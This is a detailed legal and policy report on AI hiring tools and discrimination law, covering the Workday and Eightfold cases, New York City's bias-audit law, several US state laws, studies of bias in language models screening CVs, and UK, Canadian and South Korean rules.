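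### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible "in all contexts". According to the order, the doctrine makes discrimination almost impossible to disprove once a gap exists between groups. The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the doctrine in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The EEOC had previously backed Mobley's lawsuit.

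The administration went further on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had requested the opinion. It is 25 pages long and concentrates on race (Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026)).

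The Office argues that the government may not discriminate by race, even indirectly by pushing private employers to do so. It says the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results alone, whatever their likely intent, and so push them to balance results by race. The Office calls this a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The Justice Department had made a similar argument about Colorado's 2024 act. In the Office's view, disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination.

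To keep the doctrine within that limit, the Office would change how a claim proceeds. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) lists three conditions:

- An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a "valid business purpose".
- The plaintiff would have to identify the specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity.
- The plaintiff would also have to identify an available alternative that is equally effective and causes less disparity.

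The Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar neutral tools are related to the job, so employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. It also rejects the EEOC's demand that employers validate their selection methods by gathering evidence that they measure what the job requires.

The first condition would matter most. A ranker that saves recruiters time serves a valid business purpose whether or not it picks better staff. A vendor could also argue that CV-scoring software deserves the same presumption as an aptitude test, so an employer might never have to show that the scores predict performance.

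Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparities and protects every racial group equally. She also rejects the administration's reliance on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent Supreme Court case about a state that deliberately used race to draw an electoral district. Title VII's rule on neutral practices, by contrast, does not require anyone to use race.

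The wording of Title VII supports her. Since 1991 it has required a practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", which is much stricter than rationally serving a business purpose. Congress adopted those words after the Supreme Court made the employer's defence easier in 1989. The Office has a better point about incentives, but as in the Colorado case, the reply is that an employer can reduce a disparity without favouring anyone by race.

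The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It does not change Title VII or bind any court, and private disparate-impact claims remain available, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* confirms. Mobley's lawsuit can therefore continue. His race claim under Title VII would be most at risk if courts adopted the Office's reasoning, while his age, disability and California claims rest on other statutes. States can also enforce their own laws. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that 14 state attorneys general jointly declared in September that the disparate-impact doctrine is lawful and enforceable.

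The retreat still matters to applicants who cannot find a lawyer, because they have lost the agency most likely to take up their case. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had sought broad bias audits in recent years, and some employers may now see less reason to pay for them. The EEOC has also proposed to stop requiring workforce reports on race and sex, the kind of evidence that Beeler ordered Workday to produce.

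Lawyers expect the opinion to serve as a basis for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough to end the doctrine, because Congress has since written it into the statute. The Court would have to strike down the statute or read it much more narrowly.

### Kistler v. Eightfold and credit-reporting law

A second lawsuit does not rely on disparate impact. On 20 January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring platform whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from sources such as social media and scores each from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success", according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*. The platform also labels people as, for example, a "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads their applications (Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform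 Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026)). These labels are closer to written assessments than anything in the Workday case.

The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar California law. Besides credit records, the federal act covers reports on a person's character or personal characteristics that a company supplies to employers. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are such reports. If so, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain one and would have to provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors, and Eightfold would have to get employers to certify that they were following the rules.

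Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April. It argues that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it supplies software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The answer may depend on where the data come from, since a company that compiles profiles from the internet looks much more like a reporting agency than one whose software only reads the CV an applicant sent. The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court in the same district as Mobley's. No ruling on Eightfold's motion was known by early December.

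For this claim, the plaintiffs do not need to compare racial groups or prove that the software caused a rejection. They only need to show that the law covered the report and that Eightfold ignored its duties. But a company could meet every duty and still give lower scores to Black applicants. The right to correct errors also works better for a wrong job title than for a label like "introvert", which is hard to disprove. Victims of discrimination would benefit mainly from seeing what the software wrote about them, which could help them bring a different claim.

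### What a plaintiff would have to prove about written assessments

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to write a paragraph about every applicant, and recruiters use the paragraphs to choose whom to interview. A rejected Black applicant suspects that the chatbot describes Black candidates less favourably. A chatbot's text varies from one run to the next, so her own paragraph does almost nothing to prove this.

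She would first need evidence that the chatbot assessed her at all, which Workday says most members of the age collective lack. She would then have to identify a common practice, which is feasible if the employer used one model with one standard prompt, because the combination works like a test that everyone takes. If each recruiter wrote their own prompts, the employer could cite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a nationwide class action partly because local managers had discretion over the decisions. The exception for inseparable elements would let her treat the model and prompt as one practice without explaining how the model chose its words.

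To prove a disparity, she would need the results for all applicants, with their race known or estimated. The simplest measure is the share of each group that got an interview. This comparison still works if the text is partly random, because chance variation tends to average out over many applicants while a consistent bias does not. But with few applicants, the employer could plausibly blame chance.

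She would also have to show that the paragraphs caused the gap. An expert could submit the same CVs repeatedly with names that suggest different races, and ask readers who do not see the names to rate each paragraph from 1 to 10. Suppose that ratings for the same CV and name have a standard deviation of one point, and that average ratings differ by 0.2 points between the racial groups. The expert would need about 400 paragraphs for each group of names to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A chatbot can generate that many cheaply, if the expert has the original prompt and the developer still offers the same version of the model.

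A test that changes only names would miss bias against features that correlate with race, such as attending a particular college. The expert would have to vary those features too, or compare real applicants with similar qualifications. The plaintiff would also have to show that recruiters acted on the paragraphs. Zollo and colleagues found that biased summaries changed a simulated hiring manager's choices, but a court would want evidence about the employer's own recruiters, such as interview rates before and after they started using the chatbot.

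If she succeeded, the employer would have to justify the practice. It would need to compare past assessments with how well people later did the job, and it would have no such results for the people it rejected. A fluent paragraph from the chatbot about her "limited leadership experience" is not evidence that the assessments predict performance, or even that lack of experience was why the chatbot rated her poorly.

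Suing the chatbot's developer as well would be harder than suing Workday, because a company that sells a finished assessment tool takes over part of the employer's task. The developer of a general chatbot could argue that it is more like the maker of a spreadsheet, though a chatbot that assesses each applicant itself does much more than apply the employer's criteria.

A less discriminatory alternative may be the easiest thing for the plaintiff to prove. If names caused the gap, the employer could remove them before the chatbot read the CVs, at almost no cost. If other features caused it, she would have to find an equally useful but less biased prompt or model and run the same tests on it.

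## City and state rules on AI in hiring in the United States

To prove that a hiring tool is biased, a rejected applicant needs data on how it treated other applicants, which the plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires some employers to publish such data. It forbids them to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has compared the tools' results by sex and race within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

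Illinois, California, Texas and Connecticut have since adopted their own rules, but none copied the audit requirement. Their rules rely on discrimination law and differ mainly over whether an unintended disparity is enough to make an employer liable.

### Which tools the New York City law covers

The city law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) narrows this further. The tool must produce a "simplified output", such as a score, tag, recommendation or ranking, and the employer must use that output in one of three ways:

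- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

New York City's Local Law 144 does not cover an employer that gives a CV score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight. Only the employer knows how much weight it gives each, so outsiders can hardly tell who has to comply. *Null Compliance* checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that the law did not cover theirs.

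The law covers jobs, including remote ones, that are attached to an office in the city. It applies to early screening as well as the final decision, but only for people who have applied for a specific position. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer needs no audit for software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply. That would probably exempt a feature like Workday's Fetch, which suggests past applicants for new vacancies.

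Employers and employment agencies, rather than the company that built the tool, are responsible for the audit. That company may still commission an independent audit and share it with customers.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of that group's applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get that group's impact ratio.

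Suppose an employer uses software to rank CVs from 400 men and 300 women, and 100 men and 54 women move forward. The selection rates are 25% for men and 18% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 18 ÷ 25, or 0.72. The usual benchmark is 0.8, from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in 1978 federal guidelines. If six more women had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.8.

New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that an employer must publish the result but does not have to act on it. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.72 for women, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. It would still have to comply with ordinary discrimination law, and the published ratio would be useful evidence for any rejected woman who sued.

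The ratio also doesn't account for chance. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap that large between men and women about 3% of the time, so the ratio deserves attention. With only a few dozen applicants, the same ratio would be weak evidence of bias.

Tools that give scores need a different calculation, because a score does not by itself select anyone. The auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and calculates the share of each group above it. This can miss a large disparity among the top scores, which matter most when an employer interviews only a few people. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 51 men and 49 women score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.96. If the employer interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, and they were 16 men and 4 women, women would get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate.

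The auditor must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Reporting the combinations is useful because a tool may treat women and Black applicants acceptably overall but still reject too many Black women. But the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability, both at issue in the Workday case.

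An audit normally uses data from real applicants. The auditor must not guess an applicant's race or sex from a name, so people who decline to state theirs are counted only as unknown. If there is too little real data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standard for how to create it. Employers can also pool their data, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs.

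### A chatbot's paragraph about a candidate

It is unclear whether New York City's rule covers a paragraph that a chatbot writes about a job applicant. The rule defines a "simplified output" as a prediction or a classification and excludes tools that translate or transcribe existing text, but it does not mention summaries.

The law probably covers a paragraph that ends by advising the recruiter to interview the candidate, because that is a recommendation. It probably also covers a paragraph that calls someone a "strong fit", because the rule's first example of a prediction is an assessment of a candidate's fit. Calling someone a "natural leader" might be enough too, since the rule treats assigning "a skill or trait to a candidate" as a kind of tag. A paragraph that only restates the applicant's experience is probably outside the law, but it may still be biased, as Zollo and colleagues found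 when a model's summaries changed a simulated manager's choices.

For the rule to apply, the employer must also give the paragraph enough weight. A recruiter who reads only the paragraph relies on it entirely, but if she also reads the CV, even she may not be able to tell which mattered more.

An auditor could easily measure the results of a tool that writes prose. The rule's own example is a count of how many of 100 Hispanic women get an interview "after use of an AEDT", the city's abbreviation for these tools, and the same count would work for written output. There was therefore no technical need to build the definition around scores and rankings. The drafters finished the rule when few recruiters used chatbots. Colorado's narrower coverage is harder to excuse, because its 2026 act deliberately excludes tools used only to summarise.

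### Notices and fines

At least ten business days before using a covered tool, an employer must tell applicants who live in New York City that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but under the rule the employer does not have to provide one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the law when it describes a right to opt out of the tool.

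The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, according to the text on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. A large company may prefer paying that to disclosing a bad ratio.

The department enforces only the audit and notice duties. It refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

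### The state comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". The department relied almost entirely on complaints, and RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that it received only two, partly because complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

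The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Even the comptroller's figure probably understates the problem. Researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had identified those 32 companies because they had published audits, so the sample left out companies that should have published one and did not. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) located 116 published audits by November 2024 and describes extensive difficulty in finding them and extracting their figures.

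The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better complaint handling, demonstrations of the tools and checks on whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. That change was the most likely to matter, because applicants rarely know whether an employer needed an audit.

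That reply may no longer describe the department's policy. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include pricing, subscriptions and algorithmic decision-making, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring tools.

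### How four states treat the same ranker

Suppose the CV ranker with the ratio of 0.72 unintentionally disadvantages women by penalising career breaks.

Illinois has the rule that applies most directly to a chatbot's paragraph, more so than New York City's, because its definition of AI includes generative systems and lists "content" among the outputs. House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. It forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect" of subjecting people to discrimination in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The employer's intentions are irrelevant. The provision does not specify whether an employer can justify the effect, for example by showing that career breaks predict poor performance, so courts will have to decide.

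California's civil rights regulations took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply existing state discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, which is broad enough to include written summaries. If an AI ranker penalised career breaks, a rejected woman could challenge the penalty as indirect discrimination, and the employer could try to justify it. The regulations also treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, so she might be able to sue the ranker's developer as well. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

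The regulations make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim, though they do not require a bias audit. Fisher Phillips reads them as strongly encouraging one. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that measured the ratio of 0.72 and did nothing might therefore be worse off than one that had never tested. To get credit for its tests, an employer will normally have to disclose them, which means giving up the legal privilege that kept Workday's tests secret.

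The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent, so the act would not cover the ranker unless someone had chosen the career-break penalty to exclude women. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, after giving the company 60 days to correct the problem. Fines can reach $200,000 for a violation that a company cannot correct. A company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing.

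The Texas approach has some merit because it spares employers the pressure to balance their results that the Justice Department complained of in Colorado, while still punishing companies that deliberately build discriminatory tools. But existing law already prohibited deliberate discrimination, and there is rarely written evidence that hiring software was meant to exclude anyone. Rejected applicants in Texas therefore have to rely on federal law and the state's general employment law, much as they did before.

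Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on 27 May 2026, according to Proskauer. Since 1 October 2026, the law has barred employers accused of discrimination from defending themselves by pointing out that software made or shaped the decision. Lawyers describe the reach of this provision differently. Nixon Peabody (2026) refers to decisions "based on a protected characteristic", which sounds like direct discrimination, while an article on Mondaq refers to a tool with "a discriminatory effect", which would include the career-break penalty.

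Connecticut took much of its approach to testing from California. The state body or court hearing a case must consider the quality, recency and results of any anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. But the act does not require an audit, as Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* points out. From 1 October 2027 employers must also give written notice of the tool's purpose, its trade name and the personal data it analyses. A developer can agree by contract to take over these disclosure duties. Only the attorney general will enforce them, and until the end of 2027 may first give an employer 60 days to correct a violation.

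| | Illinois | California | Texas | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an unintended disparity enough? | Yes | Yes, unless the employer justifies it | No | Probably |
| Must the employer test the tool? | No | No, but testing counts as evidence | No, but testing can support a defence | No, but testing counts as evidence |
| Must it give notice? | Yes, though the text mentions only employees | Not under these regulations, though privacy rules may require it | Not if it is a private employer | From October 2027 |
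| Can a rejected applicant sue? | Yes | Yes | Not under the AI act | Yes, but not over a missing notice |

None of the four states would have required anyone to calculate the ratio of 0.72 before rejecting the women. New York City would have required the calculation, but would not have required the employer to act on the result.

### California's Senate Bill 947

California has since added a law on managing workers with AI, but it does little for job applicants. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, partly because it overlapped with the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions. He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. California's main union federation sponsored it, and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

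From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation, and the worker must receive written notice. The worker can also ask for a description of the data the system used. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) defines an employee as someone already employed, which excludes applicants. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation.

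SB 947 defines an automated decision system by its "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", nearly the same words as New York City's rule. As with that rule, it is unclear whether "simplified output" includes prose, such as a chatbot's damning paragraph about a worker's performance.

The law bars employers from using such a system to infer an employee's protected characteristics, which could hinder bias testing. The ban makes sense as a privacy protection, but a company that lacks data on its workers' ethnicity might want to estimate it statistically to check whether a dismissal tool is biased. The law makes no express exception for this.

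### Tools that pass overall and fail job by job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, suggests that New York City's method of auditing can hide bias even when everyone follows the rules. The study draws on 4 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers. All the employers used the same vendor, whose tool labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

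The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately. According to an article on Mondaq, they found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool recommended their group at less than 80% of the comparison rate. HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* explains that the same tool could still pass an audit that combines results across positions.

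An invented example with two jobs shows how this happens:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.83 |
| Analyst job | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.63 |
| Both jobs together | 260 of 600 (43%) | 290 of 600 (48%) | 0.90 |

The combined figures slightly favour Black applicants, but for the analyst job the tool recommends Black applicants far less often than White ones. New York City's rules allow employers to combine data from different jobs, so an auditor need publish only the bottom row. Requiring a separate ratio for each type of job, at least where there are enough applicants, would reveal the problem at little extra cost.

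Some press reports overstated the result. The headline of *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described over 25% of Black applicants as "tainted by bias". DirectEmployers (2026) explains that the figure counts applications to jobs with a disparity, not people who suffered discrimination. The system may have recommended many of those applicants, and a fair system might also have rejected others. When a job has few applicants, the four-fifths rule can also flag it by chance. *Study Finds Extensive Racial Bias by AI Hiring Tools* (Teachout, 2026) concludes that the most popular platforms "routinely discriminate", but the study it discusses covered only one vendor.

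That vendor's tool has applicants play games instead of reading their CVs, and a model compares their behaviour with that of the employer's current staff in the same role. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), one of the researchers said they had no causal evidence, but guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. The current staff may also not be very diverse, which would teach the model to prefer people like them. A ranker trained on past hires could have the same fault, but the study does not show that a general language model does.

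The researchers also found that the tool tends to reject the same people wherever they apply, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. If the same people apply to four employers that each reject half of them independently, one in 16 is rejected by all four, but if all four employers follow the same model's judgement, half are. An impact ratio cannot detect this because it compares groups rather than tracking individuals across employers. Most discrimination law would not help people rejected everywhere unless they share a protected characteristic.

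### Experiments with language models as recruiters

Researchers have tested language models more directly by giving them CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. The results conflict, even on which group the models favour.

The earliest large experiment, reported in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), pointed to a strong preference for White men. It tested three models that convert text into numbers so that software can match CVs to job descriptions. Wilson and Caliskan used more than 500 CVs and more than 500 job descriptions, and added names that suggested a race and sex. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%.

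In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, while Black men scored lower than White men. At a given cutoff, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by only one to three percentage points. If 25% of one group and 22% of another cleared the cutoff, the impact ratio would be 0.88, which an auditor using the four-fifths rule would not flag. Over a million applications, a three-point gap would still affect thousands of people.

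In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the names swapped, so neither sex had better qualifications. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.76. When the models rated each CV separately, women's advantage almost disappeared. An employer could therefore create or remove most of the disparity by changing only the question it asks the model.

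Most of those models also favored the candidate listed first in the prompt. This is unfair to the second candidate but usually lawful, because position in a list is not a protected characteristic. It becomes a discrimination problem if the order correlates with such a characteristic, for example if an employer lists internal applicants first and most of them are men.

A simple test may miss bias that appears in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate worked well with a bare prompt. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race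 from clues such as the applicant's college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Since New York City sets no standard for test data, an auditor could use the bare prompt and report a good ratio for a tool that behaves differently once an employer configures it.

The conflicting results probably come from differences in the models and tasks. Software that matches texts by similarity reproduces associations from its training data fairly directly, whereas developers train chatbots further, partly to reduce prejudice, and may overcorrect. But that does not explain why Black men did worse in one of the chatbot experiments and better in another, or why the six open models in *Linguistic Triggers* penalised women more than men when job advertisements used competitive language. Developers have also replaced most of the models in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, so the results are weak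 evidence about the tools employers use now.

US discrimination law protects men and White applicants too, so a preference for women is legally no safer for an employer than a preference for men. The impact ratio used in New York City's audits suits this well because it compares every group with the one that did best. The city's annual audit schedule suits language models less well, because a developer may replace the model behind a hiring tool several times a year and the rule does not specify whether the tool then needs a new audit.

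These experiments mostly left out the recruiter. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates with advice from a simulated AI that favoured certain races. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. They were free to ignore the advice, as recruiters usually are. An employer could describe such a tool as one factor among several and conclude that Local Law 144 does not apply, even if its recruiters nearly always followed the tool's recommendations.

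## The United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Brazil

The UK and Canada rely mainly on equality law that predates language models. South Korea has a broad AI act, and Brazil's Congress is still debating one. No national law in these four countries requires private employers to publish bias audits of their hiring software, as New York City's law does.

| | Main instrument | Does it name discriminatory outputs? | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
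|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Equality Act 2010 | No | Tribunals, courts and the equality commission | In force |
| Canada | Federal and provincial human rights laws | No, but a failed AI bill did | Mainly human rights tribunals | In force |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force, but without fines for now |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | It names discriminatory bias in AI systems | The data protection authority, with other regulators | Pending in the Chamber of Deputies |

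### The UK's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland and protects nine characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. It does not mention AI, but an employer that ranks applicants with biased software is responsible for the result, just as it would be for a biased interview panel. The employer's intentions do not matter, and it must justify any indirect discrimination, as in EU law, from which much of the act derives.

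The software's developer is harder to hold liable. A developer could be liable as the employer's agent or for knowingly helping the employer to discriminate, but a company that sells a general-purpose model seldom knows what each customer does with it.

A company that offers a chatbot to the public is a service provider, and the act forbids service providers to harass their users. In Britain conduct can be harassment if it violates a person's dignity or creates a hostile environment, whereas EU law requires both. It must be reasonable for the conduct to have had that effect, but a single vicious racist insult in a private chat might qualify. The ban does not cover harassment related to religion or sexual orientation. No British court is known to have decided whether a chatbot's output counts as the conduct of the company that runs it.

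Victims mostly enforce the act themselves, in employment tribunals for cases about work and in the civil courts for cases about services. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can support their claims or investigate an organisation. It helped fund the claim of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to his account after the company's facial recognition checks. The parties settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on the software.

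The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies, such as councils, police forces and public universities, to consider discrimination in advance, with "due regard" to the need to eliminate it and advance equality of opportunity. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to check it for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the police.

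The same reasoning should apply to a council that screens job applicants with a language model. This is the closest British law comes to requiring a bias test, but it sets no method or pass mark. Private employers have the duty only if they carry out public functions.

### Automated hiring decisions after the UK's 2025 reform

Data protection law gives British job applicants some rights over automated decisions, but Parliament has recently loosened it. The UK's version of the GDPR used to prohibit most significant decisions made solely by automated means. According to Kingsley Napley, employers have been allowed to make such decisions since 5 February 2026 if they tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that involve special category data, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). That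 category includes data on ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex or age.

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, investigated how often this happens in hiring for *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers). DLA Piper (2026) summarises the ICO's test as requiring a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

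If a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-ranked of 200 CVs, however carefully, the software has in effect rejected the other 180 applicants without human review, so they should get the safeguards. The ICO's sample was small, and employers willing to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most, so the problem may be more common than its findings suggest.

The safeguards are better at catching careless errors than discrimination, because a person who rereads one rejected CV can correct an obvious mistake but cannot see that the software ranks women lower on average. The ICO has named discrimination as one of the risks it will scrutinise. In March 2026 its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions, and in April the ICO was consulting on new guidance, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance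 on automation in recruitment* (2026). The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but no fine over a biased hiring tool appears to be publicly known.

### Canada's failed bill on "biased output"

Canada once had a bill that explicitly covered discriminatory outputs, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It defined "biased output" as content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that disadvantage an individual, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. This definition would have covered a CV summary or a reference letter as well as a score. It exempted output that reduces a group's existing disadvantages, a broader exception than the one for diversity that xAI challenged in Colorado.

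The duties were narrower than the definition because they applied only to companies responsible for "high-impact" systems. These companies would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risk of biased output, but the bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to regulations. In 2023 the government proposed a list that included systems for recruitment and other employment decisions. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. No replacement was known to have become law by early December 2026.

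Job applicants therefore rely on human rights law. A federal act covers the federal government and industries such as banking and telecommunications, while provincial and territorial laws cover most other employers. In *Moore* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a complainant must show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. She does not have to prove intent.

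The employer must then justify its practice, and Canadian courts set a high standard. *Meiorin* (1999) concerned a running test for forest firefighters that most women failed. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the employer had not shown that the job required that level of fitness. The Court also held that an employer must show it could not accommodate the worker without undue hardship. An employer that rejects people because of a language model's score would similarly need to show that the score measures something the job requires.

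Since 1 January 2026, Ontario has required employers with at least 25 employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The province's definition of AI includes systems that generate content, so the rule should cover a chatbot that summarises CVs for recruiters. One sentence in the advertisement is enough, and the employer does not have to name the tool, explain what it assesses or test it for bias.

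Quebec's privacy law gives applicants more rights. A company that makes a decision solely by automated means must tell the person. On request, it must also explain the reasons and main factors, and the person can present their case to an employee who can review the decision. Like the British safeguards, these rights do not apply when a recruiter uses a biased summary but makes a genuine decision.

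### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and combines support for the industry with duties for companies that supply AI. According to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column by a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, the main duties include telling users in advance that a product relies on generative AI and labelling what it generates. The act does not prohibit such products from generating discriminatory text.

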